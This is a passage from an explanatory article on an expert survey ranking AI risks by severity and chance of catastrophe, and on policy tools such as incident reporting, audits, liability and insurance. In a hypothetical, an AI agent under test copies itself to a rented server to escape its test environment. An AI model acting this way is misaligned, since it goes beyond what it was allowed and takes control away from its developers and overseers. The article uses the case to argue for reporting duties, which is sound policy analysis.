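| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
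| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

The average severity score for false information, which already misleads people, is only 0.05 points below the score for dangerous capabilities, which include the ability to deceive people and to spread without help. The gap in the estimated chance of catastrophe is wider, but the intervals overlap. The intervals show how precisely the survey measured the experts' average opinion, not how accurate that opinion is.

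The experts also chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% chose them. Next came concentration of power (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and then dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this measure but only 20th for severity, so the results depend heavily on the question asked.

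The survey gives legislators little reason to ignore either catastrophic risks or current harms. The experts expected practical, cost-effective measures by governments and companies to reduce the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals by eight percentage points, to 9%, and to make all 24 risks less severe. The survey did not specify the measures, so the experts may have imagined very different policies.

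They largely agreed on who should act. For nearly every risk, they gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged users and the wider public the most exposed. If the same few companies are responsible for both kinds of harm, one set of duties could cover much of the problem.

### One duty, two cases

Saeri and colleagues point out that a single safeguard in a model can reduce several risks at once. They suggest that governments could use liability, compulsory insurance and transparency rules to make developers bear more of the cost of harm. Audits and compulsory incident reports would work similarly.

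Suppose a law requires AI companies to report serious incidents to a regulator within 72 hours. On Monday morning a company discovers that a customer has used its voice agent to ring 3,000 pensioners, imitating their grandchildren and asking for money. By Thursday morning the company must explain what the agent did, which safeguards failed and what it knows about the customer. The regulator can then warn banks to watch for related payments and ask other voice companies to check whether the customer has an account with them.

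Suppose instead that the company discovers that an agent it was testing has copied itself to a rented server. The company must report this to the same office by the same deadline. The regulator can then ask the server's owner to disconnect it, and can warn other developers that use the same testing software. Nobody has lost money yet, so without the duty to report, the company might have said nothing. OpenAI waited weeks before it told Australia about the Medicare breach.

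"Serious" is hard to define. If the law counted only incidents that cost more than $1 billion, the company could keep quiet about both the pensioners and the escaped agent. If it counted every scam, the regulator might miss the report about the agent among thousands about fraud. The law could use one test based on the number of victims or the money lost, and another that covered any escape from a test environment, even a harmless one. The regulator would still need some staff who understand payments and others who understand AI agents, so some competition for resources would remain.

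The same is true of audits. An auditor would need different tests for a voice tool and for an agent that might escape, and each set of tests takes time.

Liability law works better for fraud than for loss of control. A pensioner who has lost £8,000 knows how much she lost and can sue for it, if the law lets her claim against the developer. After a large enough catastrophe, the developer might not have the money to pay, and there might be no working court to hear the case. Compulsory insurance would help with losses between these extremes, because an insurer that expected to pay would have a reason to inspect the developer's precautions beforehand.
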